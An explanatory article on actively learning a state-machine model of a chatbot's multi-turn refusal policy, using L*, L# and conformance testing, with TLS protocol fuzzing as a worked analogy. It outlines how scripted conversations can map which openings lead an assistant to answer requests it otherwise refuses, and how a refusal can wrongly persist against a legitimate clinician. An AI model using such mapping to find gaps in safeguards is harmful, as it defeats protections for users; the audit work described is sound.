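# Learning a state machine of a chatbot's refusals across a conversation

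## What it means for a refusal policy to have states

A refusal policy is the rule by which a chatbot or other AI assistant answers a request, answers it in part, or refuses it. The rule is mostly implicit. It results from the model's training and the filters around the model, and an outsider cannot look it up. It depends on earlier messages as well as the current request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to refuse a request that looks ordinary on its own when earlier messages contained signs of distress or harmful intent.

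Earlier turns can also lead the assistant to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. In an invented example, a user opens a conversation by asking about the dosing of a prescription drug, and the assistant refuses. In a second conversation, the user discusses a patient's care plan for a few turns and then asks the same question in the same words, and the assistant answers.

An outsider who cannot see the model's weights, instructions or filters might try to work out the rule it follows for refusals by holding conversations with it. The result could be a state machine, a diagram with a limited number of states and an arrow from each state for every kind of message. If the diagram is accurate, a reviewer can use it to trace where any sequence of requests leads, including sequences that nobody has tried.

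### Inputs, outputs and the Mealy machine

Drawing such a diagram requires simplifying the conversation. Each input is one user message, sorted into one of a few categories. Each output is the assistant's reply, which a judge (a model or a person) labels as complied, partial or refused. The history is the whole conversation so far. If the replies involve no randomness, the inputs determine the outputs, so a list of the inputs is enough to describe a history.

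The standard model for systems of this kind is the Mealy machine. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) defines it as a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a function δ: Q × A → O × Q, where A is the set of inputs and O the set of outputs. For each state and input, δ gives exactly one output and one next state.

A machine with two states describes the invented assistant above. Here, c is a message that supplies clinical context, and d is the dosing question.

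| State | Input c | Input d |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, no context yet | complied, go to q₁ | refused, stay in q₀ |
| q₁, context given | complied, stay in q₁ | complied, stay in q₁ |

The sequence d, c, d produces refused, complied, complied. One fact about the conversation so far determines each later reply, however long the conversation gets. An assistant that ignored the history would need only one state, so the one-state machine is a natural baseline for larger machines.

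### When two histories share a state

A state is defined by how the assistant will respond to whatever comes next, so it isn't visible in a transcript. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every possible continuation w, the assistant gives the same outputs to w after u as after v. A state is a class of equivalent histories. A continuation that draws different responses after u and after v is called a distinguishing suffix, and it shows that the two histories lead to different states.

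In the example, d is a distinguishing suffix for the empty history and the history c, since the assistant refuses in the first case and answers in the second. The histories c and c, c are equivalent. So are the empty history and the history d, so a refusal in this machine doesn't affect later responses. A different assistant might become more cautious after refusing, and keep refusing the dosing question even after the user supplies context. For that assistant, the continuation c, d would distinguish the empty history from the history d, and the machine would need a third state. Experiments are needed to tell which of the two describes real assistants, and a later section on seventeen chatbots and nine models reports measurements.

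In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved what is now called the Myhill–Nerode theorem: a system has a finite machine exactly when it has finitely many of these classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Two histories that bring a machine to the same state must have the same future, so a machine with n states allows at most n classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a machine. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same input follows both, so the current state and the input determine the next state.

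Some simple rules fail the test. For example, an assistant might refuse a borderline request whenever the conversation so far contains more borderline requests than ordinary ones. After five borderline requests, five ordinary ones make the counts equal, so the assistant answers the next borderline request. After six, the same five are not enough, and it refuses. The same argument puts any two different numbers of borderline requests in different classes, so there are infinitely many classes, and no finite machine can reproduce the rule for conversations of unlimited length.

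Under this definition, a single distinguishing suffix proves that two histories differ, at least when the replies are deterministic. Proving that two histories are equivalent would require testing every continuation, and there are infinitely many. An observation can therefore justify separating two states in a learned machine, but merging histories into one state is always a conjecture that a later conversation could disprove.

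### Why the machine is an approximation

A language model processes the whole transcript again at every turn, up to a maximum length called the context window. The window holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a limited vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible contents. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine if its output is deterministic. The proof treats each possible content of the window as a state, and a new message changes the content, which moves the machine to another state.

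The theorem guarantees a machine that is too large to write down. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of L tokens, there are V to the power L possible full windows. If V and L are both 100,000, that is a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros. Viriyasuthee shows that an agent with a finite context can carry out any computation if it works on an external memory that can grow without bound, so the finiteness argument covers a plain chat model but not every system built around one.

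The project is plausible because most differences between transcripts should not affect refusals. Two conversations about a care plan may share hardly a sentence and still lead to the same answers. If so, once messages are sorted into categories and replies into three labels, a huge number of context window contents fall into a few classes. The grouping will be imperfect, because two messages in one category can draw different replies, and the same conversation can end in a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The state machines therefore need probabilities.

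We should therefore test whether a few states predict refusals well enough by comparing machines on conversations that weren't used to build them. If a three-state machine predicts the labels no better than the one-state baseline, either the history doesn't matter for these categories or the categories are too coarse to show that it does.

### Transcript, filter and account

The definition of a state does not specify where information about the past is stored. A deployed assistant could store it in several places, which behave differently in experiments.

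The transcript is the simplest candidate for the state. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". In this setting, the model has only the text to go on. The developer can also write the earlier assistant messages, so an experimenter can keep the history identical and vary only the last message. Anthropic has a beta option that keeps the conversation on the server between requests, but the text is the same.

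Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes as ordinary text from refusals by a separate classifier, which ends the response with a special status code. The interface also rejects invalid input with an error. A judge that reads only the text of replies would not distinguish these mechanisms. After a classifier refusal, further requests in that conversation keep failing until the developer resets the context, so a diagram would show this as a state whose only exit is a restart. Because the documented remedy is to change or clear the transcript, it seems that the text carries this state too and that the classifier reassesses it on each request.

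Routing can also keep state between requests. When a classifier declines a request, developers can have another model take over, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the interface then records which model served the conversation. For about an hour, later requests that allow a fallback go straight to that model. The record pairs a fingerprint of the conversation's opening with the model's name and applies across the developer's organisation, though Anthropic does not promise that it will work every time. Active learning requires replaying the same opening many times, so a learner could be affected by this record, and two identical transcripts would then reach different models depending on what the organisation had sent earlier. The response names the model that answered, so an experimenter can at least log the switch. ChatGPT also has a router, which according to OpenAI (2025)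 sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to other models.

Some researchers propose filters that keep explicit state. The system in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far a conversation has drifted in meaning, what it has disclosed so far and whether refusals are softening. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, specifies a conversation state machine with a transition function and safety conditions. Its variables include a trust level from 0 to 4 and a risk score between 0 and 1 that accumulates over the turns. The paper calls this structured monitoring rather than full verification, because the machine's inputs come from probabilistic classifiers. An outsider who learned a state machine from such a chatbot's replies could compare it with the specified one.

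The account is the hardest place to control. OpenAI also describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In May 2026 they covered self-harm and harm to others. An undated OpenAI help page describes another mechanism for certain GPT-5.6 models. After a high volume of potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, extra checks may temporarily run on every request from the account, whatever its subject. The checks slow down replies and can end in a notice that the content cannot be shown.

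Active learning depends on resetting the system to its starting state before each trial. The obvious way to reset a chatbot is to open a new conversation, but this clears only the transcript, not the account's history. A learner that sends hundreds of borderline requests may therefore change how the assistant treats its account, and the state machine it learns may be accurate only for accounts with a similar history.

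### Choosing conversations or reading logs

A state machine can be learned from behaviour passively or actively. Passive learning fits a machine to recorded runs, such as a company's chat logs. In active learning, the learner chooses input sequences, observes the outputs and uses them to choose the next inputs. *Model Learning*, a survey of the field (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019), says that a passively learned model will be wrong about any behaviour missing from the log. This weakness is acute for refusals, because revealing a state requires comparing the replies to the same borderline question after different openings, and few ordinary users ask the same question after ten different openings.

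According to the survey, the usual active learning method assumes that the system behaves as a finite automaton, that the learner knows a fixed set of inputs, and that a teacher who knows the system answers the learner's questions. None of these assumptions fits a chatbot well. Its finite machine is too large to list, its inputs are sentences in any language, and no one can certify that a proposed machine is right. Methods exist for each difficulty. Dana Angluin devised L*, the best-known active learning algorithm, in 1987 for simple yes-or-no automata. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) notes that active learning has since been extended to Mealy machines and to Markov decision processes, in which an input leads to its outcomes with fixed probabilities.

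Learning a refusal policy requires treating the assistant itself as the target, with its replies as data about its own behaviour. This is easy to confuse with the language model's role as "teacher" in *L*LM* (2024), where the target is a task. There, the model uses a plain-language description of the task to answer yes, no or unsure to questions about an automaton that represents it.

### The nearest published work

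As of early December 2026, searches of the preprint literature found no study that applies active automata learning to an assistant's refusals over the turns of a conversation. Several come close. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) relies on reading and coding long dialogue logs by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) learns a probabilistic state machine, but it learns passively, from recorded runs of an agent that tests computer systems for weaknesses, and it models the agent's strategy rather than refusals.

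The closest work is *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, AgentEval, can only start a fresh session with a customer-service agent, send messages and read the replies. In most trials, it held twelve exploratory conversations of at most six turns each, using earlier conversations to choose later ones. A language model then sorted the turns into user actions and agent activities. The resulting graph for an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions. AgentEval used such graphs to write tests for the points where an agent should check something before proceeding. The tests exposed several faults, including one where the agent cancelled a booking before the user had confirmed.

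All of this resembles the first half of an automata-learning experiment, but the graph is not a Mealy machine. Each node records what the agent has just done, and each arrow records that one activity followed another. Two conversations that both end in a refusal with an explanation therefore reach the same node, even if the agent would treat the next request differently in each. A machine in the Myhill–Nerode sense would have to put those conversations in different states, which is necessary for showing whether an earlier refusal changes later answers.

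Lin and colleagues do not use active automata learning because, they write, it relies on queries "that a conversational target does not answer". They are right about one kind of query, since no chatbot can confirm that a proposed machine matches it everywhere. Bank cards and network servers can't do this either, but researchers have learned machines of both by substituting a finite set of tests. The other kind of query only requires sending the system a chosen sequence of inputs from a fresh start and observing what it does, and AgentEval's own two operations are enough to do this with an agent.

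## A three-state refusal policy learned by asking questions

A membership query runs a chosen input sequence from a fresh start, which for a chatbot means one scripted conversation. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine and is told whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the learner also receives a counterexample, an input sequence on which the machine and the system disagree. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, proved that a learner who can make both kinds of query will find the correct automaton, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the automaton's size.

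We can follow her algorithm, L*, from start to finish on a small invented assistant. Users send it three kinds of message: c gives a professional context, r is a borderline request, and b is a harmless question. The assistant answers (A) or refuses (R), and it always gives the same replies to the same sequence of messages. Later sections deal with real assistants, which are less consistent, and real messages, which don't fall into three kinds.

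| State | Input c | Input r | Input b |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, new conversation | A, go to C | R, go to G | A, stay in N |
| C, context accepted | A, stay in C | A, stay in C | A, stay in C |
| G, on guard | A, stay in G | R, stay in G | A, go to N |

If the user gives a professional context at the start, the assistant answers everything afterwards. But if a borderline request comes first, the assistant refuses it and keeps refusing borderline requests until the user asks a harmless question, which returns the conversation to N. Giving a professional context before then gets a polite reply but doesn't end the refusals. This policy is one version of the assistant described earlier that becomes more cautious after refusing.

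The learner knows the three inputs and the two outputs. It doesn't know the table above, or even how many states there are.

### The first table finds two states

In L*, the learner records the chatbot's replies in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the last reply to the history followed by the continuation. The columns are initially the three single messages. The upper rows are histories that the learner treats as states, and the lower rows extend each of them by one message.

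At the start, the only upper row is the empty history, and the lower rows are c, r and b. After c, the assistant answers all three messages, so row c is A A A. No upper row matches it, so the learner has found a new state. It moves c to the upper part and adds c c, c r and c b to the lower part. Every lower row now matches an upper row, so the table is closed.

| Part | History | c | r | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
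| upper | (empty) | A | R | A |
| upper | c | A | A | A |
| lower | r | A | R | A |
| lower | b | A | R | A |
| lower | c c | A | A | A |
| lower | c r | A | A | A |
| lower | c b | A | A | A |

A closed table can be read as a machine in which each upper row is a state and each lower row shows where a message leads. Row r is the same as the empty row, so the learner concludes that a refused request leaves the assistant in the same state. The resulting two-state machine is the one from the dosing example in the previous section, with a harmless question added. In this machine, a professional context works no matter when the user gives it.

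### One conversation splits a state

The learner now asks an equivalence query. Suppose the answer is the counterexample r, c, r. The two-state machine predicts refused, answered, answered, but the assistant's replies are refused, answered, refused.

The learner uses the counterexample to find which histories it wrongly merged. Its machine treats the history r as equivalent to the empty history, so the learner drops the first r and sends the rest, c and then r, in a new conversation. The assistant answers both messages, but when they follow an initial r, it refuses the second. The suffix c r therefore distinguishes the two histories, and the learner adds it as a fourth column.

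In that column, the entry is A for the empty history and R for the history r. Row r no longer matches any upper row, so the learner moves it to the upper rows and adds its three extensions.

| Part | History | c | r | b | c r | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | A | R | A | A | N |
| upper | c | A | A | A | A | C |
| upper | r | A | R | A | R | G |
| lower | b | A | R | A | A | N |
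| lower | c c | A | A | A | A | C |
| lower | c r | A | A | A | A | C |
| lower | c b | A | A | A | A | C |
| lower | r c | A | R | A | R | G |
| lower | r r | A | R | A | R | G |
| lower | r b | A | R | A | A | N |

The table is closed again, and the state machine it describes matches the assistant's refusal policy. The table has 40 cells, but 21 conversations of at most four messages are enough to fill it, because each conversation shows a reply at every turn and several cells share a conversation.

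Adding a single column is a later improvement by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. In Angluin's original version, the learner adds every opening part of the counterexample as an upper row, which here means r, r c, and r c r. It then checks the table for consistency, meaning that two upper rows that look the same must still look the same after any further message. The rows for the empty history and r are identical, but they lead to different rows after c, so the learner adds the same column, c r. The final machine is the same, but the table has 16 rows instead of 10, and long counterexamples add many more unnecessary rows.

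### What single-turn tests miss

The assistant replies to any single message the same way in states N and G, answering c and b and refusing r. Test requests that are each sent in a new conversation reach only N. Someone who also sent a test request after a refusal, to see whether the refusal changed anything, would find no difference.

Longer tests can miss the state too. All nine possible two-message conversations agree with the wrong two-state machine, as do 26 of the 27 three-message conversations, the exception being r, c, r. A tester could run every one of these conversations except r, c, r and still report that a refusal has no lasting effect.

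The mistake would matter to a reviewer concerned that the assistant refuses legitimate users. The two-state machine predicts that a clinician who is refused and then explains her profession will get an answer. In fact, the assistant will refuse her again, though it answers the same question from a colleague who introduced himself first. Neither single-turn refusal rates nor the two-state machine would reveal this kind of case.

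Asking a question can also change the assistant's state. Suppose the learner is trying to find out which of the three states the assistant is in. If it sends r, a refusal rules out C, but the assistant is now in G whether it began in N or in G. If it sends c, the assistant answers from any state, and moves to C if it began in N. If it sends b, an assistant in G moves to N. Every possible first message therefore brings two of the possible starting states to the same state without revealing which one the assistant began in, and no later message can tell them apart. No single conversation can identify the starting state, even if the learner adapts its messages to the replies. The learner has to replay the same history from a fresh start and try a different continuation, which is why resets are so important to the method.

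### Learning by apartness

The observation table is a slightly clumsy way to store conversations, because the learner must fill in every column for every row, even when it doesn't need the entry. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm called L# ("L sharp") that instead stores conversations in an observation tree, where each node is a history and each branch is a message with its reply.

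Two nodes are apart if the learner has observed a suffix that distinguishes them, called the witness. Further observations can never undo apartness, but nodes that aren't apart yet may still turn out to be different states. L# maintains a basis, which is a set of nodes that are all apart from each other, so each is certainly a separate state. The frontier consists of the nodes one message beyond the basis, which the learner still has to place.

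The learner applies four rules:

1. If a frontier node is apart from every node in the basis, it is a new state and joins the basis.
2. If a basis node has an input that the learner hasn't tried, the learner tries it.
3. If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner runs the witness that separates those two. Their replies to it differ, so the new reply must differ from at least one of them, and the query always rules out a candidate.
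4. If each frontier node has exactly one candidate left, the learner builds a machine and asks an equivalence query.

On the invented assistant, the learner starts with the empty history as its basis and tries c, r and b. With only one basis node, each of the three frontier nodes has one candidate, so the first machine has a single state. This machine is the baseline of an assistant that ignores the history. A counterexample such as c, r refutes it, because the assistant answers r after c but refuses it in a new conversation. The learner then adds the node c to the basis, with r as the witness.

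Seven more membership queries lead to the same wrong two-state machine as before. The counterexample r, c, r then shows that the node r is apart from the empty history, because the tree already contains the conversation c, r from the first counterexample. The node r joins the basis, and six more queries place the remaining frontier nodes. This run takes 16 membership queries and three equivalence queries in total.

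A judge may be unable to label some replies. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, adapt the method to yes-or-no automata where some answers are "don't care". Two nodes then count as apart only if the same continuation gives definite, conflicting answers from each. This makes learning harder, because two nodes may be impossible to merge even when no single continuation shows it, and finding the smallest machine is NP-hard. Their learner uses a constraint solver to find that machine and solved almost all of one standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each. The resulting machine may predict either label wherever the judge gave none. That is acceptable if the label doesn't matter to the reviewer, but not if it matters and the judge found the reply hard to label.

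### How many questions it takes

*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* contains a computer-checked proof of an upper limit for L#. For a machine with n states and k inputs, and counterexamples of at most m inputs, the learner needs no more than

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries, counting both kinds. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of the total comes from placing the frontier. Each of the n states has k successors, and the learner may have to compare each successor with all n states, which gives about k·n² queries. The logarithm comes from the counterexamples. The learner finds the faulty merge by repeatedly halving the part of the counterexample that it still has to examine, so a conversation of 20 messages costs only a few extra queries.

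For the invented assistant, with three states, three message categories and counterexamples of at most three messages, the limit is 57, and the run above used 19. For a more realistic policy with ten states, 12 message categories and counterexamples of up to 20 messages, the limit is 1,486. Doubling the number of categories roughly doubles the limit, while doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it. Using finer categories is therefore more practical than learning a policy with many states, though finer categories may also reveal more states.

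Learning usually takes fewer queries than this limit. On models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, Vaandrager and colleagues found that L# needed between kn and 4kn membership queries. For 12 inputs and ten states, that would mean 120 to 480 scripted conversations. The experiment would be modest even with repetitions to deal with varying replies.

The proof also shows that the limit is the same whether the learner sees every reply or only the last one. A judge could therefore label only the final reply of each membership query without weakening the guarantee, which would save work if the judge is a person.

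All of these numbers depend on someone answering the equivalence queries and supplying counterexamples. The same paper shows that if the teacher answers a wrong proposal with only "no", no learner can always learn the machine in a polynomial number of queries. The proof uses a machine that, like a combination lock, accepts exactly one sequence of n inputs. With k possible inputs at each step, there are k to the power n combinations, and each failed attempt eliminates at most one. For 12 kinds of message and a combination of five, that is 248,832 sequences. An assistant whose behaviour changed only after one particular series of five messages would be just as hard to learn.

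A chatbot doesn't tell the experimenter when a proposed machine is wrong, so the experimenter has to find counterexamples by testing. Most of the difficulty of learning the machine lies in finding them.

### Random tests in place of an equivalence query

A human expert can hardly be expected to answer equivalence queries correctly, so Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proposed replacing them with random tests. With a chatbot, the learner draws conversations at random from a fixed distribution, runs them, and compares the replies with the machine's predictions. The first disagreement is the counterexample. If a set number of tests produces no disagreement, the learner accepts the machine.

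The number of tests depends on two tolerances. The experimenter chooses ε, the share of conversations on which an accepted machine may be wrong, and δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with a machine that is worse than that. For the i-th machine that the learner proposes, the number of tests is

⌈(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)⌉.

A machine that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of conversations passes one test with probability at most 1 − ε, so it passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. When q is set by the formula, this probability is at most δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. The total risk of accepting such a machine is therefore at most δ, however many machines the learner proposes.

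With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before. These numbers don't depend on how many states the assistant has or how many kinds of message there are, so the method suits a system of unknown size. However, *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), which uses the same formula, notes that it guarantees only approximate accuracy, whereas true equivalence queries allow exact identification.

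The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If the learner draws three-message conversations with all 27 sequences equally likely, the wrong two-state machine errs on one in 27, or 3.7%, and the chance that 369 tests all miss the error is less than one in a million. If the learner instead draws its tests from logs of ordinary use, and a conversation revealing state G turns up once in a thousand, the chance that 369 tests all miss the error is 69%. The guarantee still holds, because an error rate of 0.1% is well within the tolerance of 1%, but the learner will probably accept a machine that lacks state G, the state that makes this assistant interesting.

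Logs are the right source of tests for predicting how often ordinary users will meet a refusal, but a poor one for finding out whether an unusual path exists, especially since someone looking for a gap in the policy will not choose messages the way the average user does. An experimenter can oversample refusals followed by an explanation, or any other pattern that seems likely to matter. The guarantee then covers the oversampled distribution, but oversampling helps only with patterns the experimenter has thought of.

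### Trying every short continuation

Conformance testing, which checks a software system against a proposed state machine, offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a distribution. In its classic procedure, the W-method, the tester chooses a number e of states that the system might have beyond the machine's n. Each test has three parts: a sequence that leads to a known state, any sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, and a distinguishing suffix that checks which state the system has reached. The tester runs every combination. If the system's outputs always match the machine's, and the system has no more than n + e states, the machine is correct for conversations of every length.

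In the two-state machine, the states are the empty history and c, and the suffix r tells them apart. The number of extra states the tests allow for is e. With e = 0, the middle part has at most one message, which gives eight tests, and the assistant's replies match the wrong machine's on all of them. With e = 1, the middle part can have two messages, which gives 26 combinations, 22 of them distinct. One of these is r, c, r, with r c as the middle part and r as the suffix, and it reveals the missing state. Allowing for one extra state is exactly enough here because the assistant has one more state than the machine.

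Testing a larger policy takes too many sequences to be practical. With ten states, 12 kinds of message and e = 2, each state has 1 + 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,885 middle parts. That makes 18,850 sequences before the tester adds any suffixes, compared with at most 1,486 queries to learn the machine. Allowing for a third extra state raises the number of sequences to 226,210.

The guarantee also depends on the number of states, which nobody can check for a chatbot. No finite set of tests can remove this condition because, as Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) point out in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, some other machine will always give the same outputs on every test in the set. Choosing e is best understood as deciding how many undiscovered states are worth the testing needed to rule them out. The experimenter should report the bound with the result, as in "this is the only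 machine with up to 12 states that fits these replies".

Researchers often run the three-part tests with random middle parts and stop when the budget runs out. Vaandrager and colleagues did this when they compared L# with three older algorithms, repeating each experiment 100 times. The algorithms differed in the learning phase, but their total effort was very close once the tests were included, apparently because testing took up most of it. They also cite an industrial study of 202 software components from ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Active learning recovered the interface protocols of 134 components within the time limit, and testing proposed machines was again the main obstacle to scaling up. Reducing the effort of learning refusal policies therefore depends on finding tests that the experimenter can safely leave out, since a better learning algorithm will do little to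 help.

### Leaving out tests that end in known errors

Kruger and colleagues study one way to shorten tests. In many systems, most inputs are invalid in most states and lead to an error, after which every further input also leads to an error, as with a closed network connection. A learner that can recognize these persistent errors can end each test at the first one, because the rest of the test would add no information.

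The saving grows if the learner also has a reference, a description of which input sequences produce errors. A reference is sound if every sequence it marks as an error produces one, and complete if it marks all such sequences. With a sound reference, the learner can stop a test before the error instead of after it. It can also declare two nodes apart without asking another question if it has seen a continuation succeed from one node and the reference marks that continuation as an error from the other. In the paper's toy version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, a sound and complete reference reduces a set of seven tests to one test of two messages.

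In experiments, the researchers counted each input the learner sent and each reset, up to a limit of one million in total. The largest of their industrial models had 115 states. With a sound and complete reference, the learner recovered it with 8,368 inputs on average. Given only the fact that errors persist, it had found 73 states when it passed the limit, and ordinary L# had found 27. However, the researchers extracted these references from the models themselves, and they consider it unrealistic to obtain such a precise one for that kind of system. For TLS, they wrote cautious references by hand from the public specification. These were sound but incomplete, and they still reduced the number of inputs and resets needed for every model.

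Refusals by Anthropic's separate classifier fit this pattern because they persist until the developer resets the context. A learner that detects the status code for these refusals can end the conversation and use its remaining queries elsewhere.

Ordinary refusals aren't persistent errors, as the invented assistant shows. If the learner treats R as a persistent error, it ends every conversation at the first refusal. It then builds a machine with N, C and a dead end, in which the assistant refuses everything after one refused request. The assistant would actually answer a harmless question straight after a refusal. The tests can't correct the mistake, because the learner ends them at the first refusal too.

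A wrong reference does similar damage. Kruger and colleagues redirected four arrows in correct references for TLS and gave the altered references to the algorithm that assumes soundness. It returned a wrong model in 55.6% of runs, and in 87.1% when another program had derived the references from random logs. The algorithm did not report a problem in either case.

For a chatbot, the obvious reference is the developer's published policy, which lists requests the assistant is supposed to refuse. A learner that assumes the policy is correct will never send those requests, so it can't discover that the assistant answers one of them after a certain opening. The machine it returns will match the policy on exactly the points a reviewer wanted to check. Kruger and colleagues also describe a version that uses the reference only to decide what to try first. It keeps the usual guarantee even if the reference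 is wrong, but on TLS it usually took about as much work as learning without a reference.

They leave recoverable errors to future work. State G is one such error, since a single harmless question ends it.

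## Communication protocols: turning messages into a small alphabet

The invented assistant in the previous section received only three kinds of message. Real users write sentences, and network software exchanges packets full of keys and random numbers, so a learner needs a way to translate each message into one of a small set of symbols. Researchers have solved this problem most often for communication protocols, the rules by which programs exchange messages.

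### Nine implementations of TLS

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client proposes encryption methods (the ClientHello message), helps to establish the keys (ClientKeyExchange) and announces that it will encrypt from then on (ChangeCipherSpec). Its last handshake message, Finished, contains a keyed hash of all the earlier ones, which lets the server check that nobody has altered them. The two sides should exchange application data only after this check. A server that processes each message correctly can still be insecure if it accepts messages in the wrong order.

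De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, learned state machines of nine implementations with LearnLib, a software library that uses a version of L*. Their usual alphabet for servers had eight symbols: the four messages above, an empty client certificate, ordinary application data, empty application data and a heartbeat request, which one side sends to keep a connection alive. They tested each proposed machine with the W-method, allowing for two extra states, and cut a test short once the server had closed the connection. These are six of their 14 results:

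| Server software | States | Membership queries | Test queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
| Java Secure Socket Extension 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 41 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | 680 | 2,348 | 16 min |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

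The last server needed as many membership queries as the Java Secure Socket Extension but more than ten times as many tests. It doesn't close the connection at the end of the protocol, so the researchers could not end its tests early. Chatbots usually keep a conversation open after a refusal, so they resemble this server more than the others.

In ten of the 14 runs, the number of membership queries equals the number of cells in an observation table with one column per message. For n states and k messages, that table has nk + 1 rows and therefore k(nk + 1) cells. GnuTLS 3.3.12, with eight messages and seven states, took 8 × 57 = 456 queries. The other four runs, on GnuTLS 3.3.8 and three versions of OpenSSL, needed more queries than the formula gives, presumably because counterexamples had enlarged the table.

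To find flaws, the researchers first looked for unexpected paths that led to an exchange of application data, and then for unnecessary states. In GnuTLS 3.3.8, a heartbeat request during the handshake led to a parallel set of states, where the handshake seemed to continue normally but failed at the Finished message. The researchers found the reason in the source code. The server kept the handshake messages in a buffer to compute the hash, and the heartbeat emptied it. If both sides emptied their buffers at the same moment, the handshake succeeded without any check on the earlier messages. The developers fixed the bug, and the state machine for version 3.3.12 has no such states.

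The Java diagram had a second path to application data, on which the client never sent ChangeCipherSpec. The server then accepted unencrypted data from the client, although both applications would have treated the connection as secure. The repaired version still has nine states, so counting states alone would not have revealed the flaw. In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake led to a state where the server answered every message with the same error. Closer inspection showed that the server had started using the same keys in both directions.

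### What the mapper does

LearnLib never handles a packet in these experiments. It exchanges symbols with a mapper, the program that translates between symbols and real messages. For the symbol ClientKeyExchange, the mapper works as follows:

1. It builds a real message from the server's public key, which it fetched in advance, and the random values of this connection. If the client has already announced encryption, it encrypts the message.
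2. It sends the message and waits for a fixed time, between 100 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds depending on the server.
3. It decrypts the reply if necessary and gives the learner the names of the messages in it. If nothing arrives, it returns the symbol Empty. Two more symbols stand for a reply that it cannot decrypt and for a closed connection.
4. When the learner asks for a reset, it restores its stored values and prepares for a new connection.

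For a chatbot, the mapper would choose a sentence for a symbol such as "dosing question", add it to the transcript, send it and pass the reply to the judge. The judge's label is the symbol that goes back to the learner.

The learned machine always describes the system and the mapper together, so the mapper's own memory can affect the result. For example, OpenSSL 1.0.1j accepts a second ClientHello, but the learned machine shows no path from there to a successful connection. This is because OpenSSL restarts its record of the handshake at each ClientHello, while the mapper restarts its own only when the connection begins, so their hashes differ. A client that kept its record the way OpenSSL does would have connected successfully.

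In chat, this problem can arise when a scripted message doesn't fit the conversation. Suppose the mapper's sentence for a follow-up question is "Thanks, and what about children?" This sounds natural after an answer but odd after a refusal, and the assistant might react to the oddness. The experimenter can choose sentences that make sense after any reply, or write two versions and have the mapper select one based on the last label. With two versions, the symbol no longer stands for the same text everywhere, so the report of the experiment should include both.

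### When a symbol is too coarse

A mapper that hides an important detail makes a deterministic system look random. SIP, a protocol for setting up internet phone calls, gives each call an identifier. Suppose a mapper has one symbol for "invite" and one for "acknowledge", and picks the identifiers itself. In one run it acknowledges the call it just started, and the other side accepts. In another run it sends the acknowledgement with a different identifier, and the other side rejects it. The learner sent the same two symbols in both runs but received different results, which no Mealy machine can produce.

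The two runs also show how to repair the mapper. The experimenter can turn one run into the other by changing one detail at a time until the reply changes. Here, the reply depends on whether the two identifiers match, so the mapper needs separate symbols for "acknowledge the current call" and "acknowledge another call". Learning then resumes with the larger alphabet. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Ali and colleagues describe a version that refines the abstraction automatically whenever it causes such a conflict.

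Fides Aarts, Frits Vaandrager and colleagues built the procedure into a tool called Tomte. In 2012 they reported that it had learned models of SIP and of the biometric passport without a hand-made abstraction. It applies to systems that may test whether two data values are equal but don't calculate with them. This restriction makes the search for a split manageable, because the tool only has to find which equality matters. Two differently worded requests to a chatbot, however, can differ in tone, length, detail, implied purpose and much else, and there is no complete list of differences to try.

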